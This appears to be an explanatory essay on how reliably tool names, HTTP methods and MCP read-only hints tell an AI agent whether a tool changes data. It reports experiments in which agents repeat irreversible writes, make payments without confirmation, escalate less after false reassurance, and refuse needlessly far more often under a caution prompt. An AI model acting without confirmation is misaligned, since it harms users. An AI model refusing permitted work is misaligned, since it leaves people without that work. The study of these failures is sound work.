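The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 40 percent of tools write, that authors wrongly label 5 percent of those as read-only, and that they correctly label 90 percent of the tools that only read. Out of 1,000 tools:

- 400 write, and 20 of these have a read-only label.
- 600 only read, and 540 of these have the label.

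The label therefore appears on 560 tools, of which 20 write. An agent that sees the label should lower its estimate of the chance that the tool writes from 40 percent to about 3.6 percent. If authors mislabelled 20 percent of the tools that write, 80 of the 620 labelled tools would write, or 12.9 percent.

| Tools that write | Writers labelled read-only | Readers labelled read-only | Chance that a labelled tool writes |
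|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 90% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 10% | 90% | 6.9% |
| 40% | 20% | 90% | 12.9% |
| 65% | 5% | 90% | 9.4% |
| 40% | 5% | 40% | 7.7% |

The fourth row uses a higher prior, equal to the share of tool use that Stein attributed to tools for acting on the world in February 2026. In the last row, authors are no more likely to mislabel a tool that writes, but they often forget to label tools that only read, so wrong labels make up a larger share of all labels.

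No study has measured the mislabelling rate directly. Yao and colleagues calculated the closest figures, 5.4 percent and at least 10.6 percent, for destructive tools with a reassuring label and no confirmation step. These figures include "non-destructive" labels, so they can't go directly into the formula, but they suggest that the invented 5 percent is not too pessimistic.

Whether 3.6 percent is low enough to skip asking the user depends on how much harm an unexpected write would do. Suppose that asking causes one unit of annoyance and always prevents the harm. Asking is then worthwhile if the write would do more than 28 units of harm, because 1 divided by 0.036 is about 28. At 12.9 percent, the threshold falls to about 8. A stray calendar entry may be below both thresholds, but a deleted database is far above them. A read-only label from an unknown author therefore shouldn't be enough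 for an agent to skip asking before it uses a tool that could delete a database.

Small risks also add up across tools. If an agent uses 50 tools labeled read-only, and each has an independent 3.6 percent chance of writing, the chance that at least one of them writes is 1 − 0.964⁵⁰, or about 84 percent. On average, 1.8 of the 50 would write.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because each author tends to label tools in the same way. In Afsar's random sample, every server had annotations on either all of its tools or none, and Shi and colleagues found that a small group of servers accounted for most of the wrong descriptions. If wrong labels cluster in the same way, the average number of surprises stays at 1.8, but more agents will meet none and a few will meet several.

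If a tool labeled read-only turns out to write, an agent should distrust the server's other labels. Suppose that 90 percent of server authors are careful and label 1 percent of their writing tools read-only, while the other 10 percent are careless and do so for 41 percent. The average is still 5 percent, so when an unknown author's first tool is labeled read-only, the chance that it writes is 3.6 percent. If it does write, the chance that its author is careless rises from 10 to 82 percent. The chance that the same author's next tool labeled read-only also writes is then about 20 percent.

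A missing label can also be evidence. In the original example, 440 tools have no read-only label and 380 of them write, so an agent that sees no label should raise its estimate of the chance of a write from 40 to 86 percent. This holds only if the server's author labels tools at all. If none of the server's tools have labels, the estimate should stay near 40 percent.

### Three signals from one author

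Suppose a tool is called `get_events`, sends a GET request and has the description "Returns the user's events". To an agent, the name, the request method and the description may seem to be three pieces of evidence that the tool only reads data.

Odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, make the problem easier to see. In the original example, the odds of a write are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Because 5 percent of writers and 90 percent of readers have the label, seeing it divides the odds by 18, which gives 1 to 27. If the name, the method and the description were independent and each as informative as that label, the agent would divide by 18 three times, and the chance of a write would fall to about 1 in 8,700.

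But all three signals probably come from one belief. An author who wrongly thinks that a function only reads will put `get` in its name, choose GET and write a harmless description. To combine the signals correctly, the agent has to estimate how often a tool that writes, despite having `get` in its name, also uses GET and has a harmless description. If such tools nearly always do, and tools that only read are just as consistent, the method and the description add almost no evidence. The chance that the tool writes stays at about 1 in 28, and an agent that treated the three signals as independent would underestimate it by a factor of roughly 300.

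Software can make the signals even more dependent on each other. PraisonAI's documentation describes a function that infers hints from a tool's name. It marks `config.set` as idempotent because "set" is on its list of idempotent words, so the hint adds no information to the name. StackOne calculates its read-only and destructive hints from the same list of effects, so one mistake in that list can make both wrong. StackOne never infers idempotence from the HTTP method, which it considers a poor guide once an action has several steps.

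Disagreement between an author's signals is more useful than agreement. If a tool named `get_events` has the description "Returns and clears pending events", at least one of the two is misleading, and the agent should assume that the call changes something until it knows more. For independent support, the agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on the author's belief. For example, a reviewer might have compared a test account before and after a call, or the server might accept the call with a credential that it strictly limits to reading.

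### When a label spares its author a prompt

According to Outreach, whose MCP server gives agents access to its sales software, most MCP clients approve read-only tools automatically and ask the user before running destructive ones. An author who wants a tool to run without asking the user therefore has a reason to label it read-only.

This can make a label less reliable even if no one lies. Suppose the calendar's author has a tool that lists events and also records when the user last looked at them. The author could defend either label, but "read-only" avoids a prompt on every call. If many authors choose "read-only" in doubtful cases, the share of tools that write data but are labeled read-only might rise from 5 to 20 percent of all tools that write. The agent would see the same label, but the chance that a tool with that label writes data would rise from 3.6 to 12.9 percent.

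The incentive also leads some authors of harmless tools to add labels they would otherwise have left out, because they dislike prompts. Suppose that prompts raise the share of read-only tools with a correct label from 40 to 90 percent, and that 5 percent of tools that write were mislabelled as read-only to begin with. The label remains at least as informative as before if that 5 percent rises to no more than about 11 percent. Whether prompts make labels better or worse overall thus depends on which group of authors responds more.

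Tool developers wrote most existing labels when few hosts acted on them. Yao and colleagues propose that every host ask about tools without a reassuring label. Their estimate of the benefit assumes that the labels would stay the same, but the policy would give developers a much stronger reason to change them.

Some developers also leave out safeguards because they expect the host to have them. Yao and colleagues quote a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Most of the hosts in their study do not gate these calls. They also found 168 tools that normally request the user's confirmation before a destructive action, but 130 of these still run if the host can't relay the request.

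The Model Context Protocol maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which a system enforces. If a proposed label is useful only when it is true, they want developers to put it in a part of the system that can enforce it, such as the permission checks. An author gains nothing by falsely labelling a tool read-only if the server refuses every change the tool attempts. Where enforcement isn't possible, reviewers can at least discourage false labels by removing mislabelled tools from a directory.

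### The conventions compared

| Declaration | What it states | What can stop a breach | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, such as `get_events` | What the author thinks the operation is for | Nothing | False-safe error if the operation also removes or records something |
| HTTP method | Whether the client is asking for a change | Nothing in the protocol | False-safe error with a misused GET, false alarm with a search by POST |
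| OpenAPI description | The form of the request, including its method | A server that checks scopes | The same errors as the method |
| MCP read-only hint | Whether the tool changes its environment | Nothing in the protocol | False alarm if missing, false-safe error if wrong |
| Effect type in Haskell or Koka | Which kinds of effect the code may have | The compiler | False alarm, because a remote read looks like a remote deletion |
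| Solidity's `view` in a static call | That the blockchain's state stays the same | The virtual machine | False alarm for a function that only adds a log entry |
| Dry-run option | What a real run would change | The program's own code | False-safe error if the program ignores the option |
| Host's list of read-only commands | What the host's developers consider harmless | A sandbox, if the host has one | False alarm for any harmless command not on the list |

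An agent usually needs to know whether a tool will change something. The MCP hint comes closest to indicating this, but nothing in the protocol checks that the hint is accurate. Haskell's compiler does check its types, but they don't show whether a remote call will change anything. A read-only credential prevents changes to the service's own records, but it doesn't prevent emails or charges unless the server's developers classify those as changes too.

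Under cautious defaults like MCP's, a forgotten label at worst makes an agent too careful. HTTP has no such default because every request must have a method, so a developer who chooses GET without thinking accidentally declares that the request is read-only.

### Do warnings make agents more careful?

An agent that applied Bayes' rule would become more cautious after a reliable warning and less cautious after a reliable reassurance. Recent experiments suggest that real agents follow this pattern only loosely.

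Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services for payments, email, support tickets and other tasks. A request to change something would time out or return an error, and the agent had to decide whether to repeat it. In some runs the first request had already taken effect, so repeating it created a duplicate. Li then changed the tools' descriptions and compared the results on 216 matched runs:

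| Description | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Original | 22% |
| With a "not idempotent" warning on every write | 24% |
| Without notes on how soon changes become visible | 34% |

The warning didn't help. Many agents already checked for the first request before repeating it, so the warning may have added nothing to what they assumed. The notes on visibility mattered more, probably because they affected what an agent could conclude from a check. Li's services also had machine-readable hints like MCP's, but the agents never saw them, so the experiment tested prose warnings.

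A direct instruction to perform every action exactly once worked better. Each task ended with this instruction, and when Li removed it, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent in cases where an immediate check could have revealed what had happened. Most of the increase came from weaker models, which went from 29 to 51 percent, while the strongest models went from 4 to 7 percent. The agents were no more careful with irreversible actions. They repeated an email or a comment without checking in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for reversible actions, a difference that could be due to chance.

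Reassurance had a clearer effect in one case. Li added a protective layer that told agents it would check before allowing any identical request, but it couldn't detect requests still in progress. With such requests, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help in 3 percent of runs, down from 12 percent, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 percent.

Offering an idempotency key on every write reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 percent, and agents attached a key in 98 percent of runs. No change of wording reduced duplicates nearly as much. The keys worked by making repeated requests harmless, so the result doesn't show that the agents became more careful.

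The same caution applies to *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026). Wang kept the task, service and model the same and changed only the interface. Three models each tried both versions, giving 72 pairs of runs in each test. Interfaces that stated an action's effects reduced duplicates by 56.9 percentage points, and changes based on outdated information or withdrawn permission by 50.0 points. But these interfaces also enforced some of what they stated, for instance by ignoring repeated requests, so the results don't show how much the information alone would have achieved.

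Kovalenko and Redchych tried to teach a small model to use effect labels. They wrote each office tool's effect into its description and renamed the tools in a third of the training examples, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar names. They then tested it on 547 online shopping tasks with tools it had never seen:

| Model | Payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation |
|---|---|
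| Before any training | 7 |
| Trained without effect labels | 24 |
| Trained with effect labels and some new names | 19 |

The fall from 24 to 19 could be due to chance. The share of purchases made after a proper confirmation rose from 32 to 50 percent, but the researchers changed the labels and names together, so it isn't clear which change helped. They think the model needed to see destructive tools under many more names during training. The original model asked for confirmation more reliably than either trained version, so training a model to use tools efficiently may make it ask less reliably.

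Wording can have a large effect, although the evidence comes from very few cases. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested agents on seven cases involving a litigation hold, an order to preserve documents for a lawsuit. Two versions described the same facts, but only one explicitly warned of the risk. DeepSeek V4 Pro refrained from the critical action in every case with the warning and in none without it. GPT-5.4 refrained in 95 percent of runs with the warning and 48 percent without it, and Gemini 3 Flash in 43 and 14 percent, but with so few cases the differences for these two models could be due to chance. An agent that stops only when it sees a warning is reacting more to the word "risk" than to the facts, and a tool's author can leave that word out.

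More caution isn't always better. In a set of 51 cases, a prompt that told Gemini 3 Flash to put caution first raised its rate of unnecessary refusals from 9.8 to 86.3 percent.

Agents seem to rely heavily on descriptions when they choose and use tools. *AgentPerturb* (2026) made 67 changes to the tools available to the model Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description lowered the model's success rate more than adding a fake tool or removing a real one, each of which lowered it by only about five percentage points. These tests measured whether the model finished its task, so they don't show whether a different description would make it more careful.

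None of these experiments isolates the effect of the verb in a function's name or of an MCP hint. To do that, researchers could give agents the same calendar function under the names `get_events` and `sync_events`, with and without a read-only hint, and count how often the agents call it without asking. Researchers would also need a version with a false hint, to see whether agents notice that the calendar has changed and stop trusting the server's other labels.
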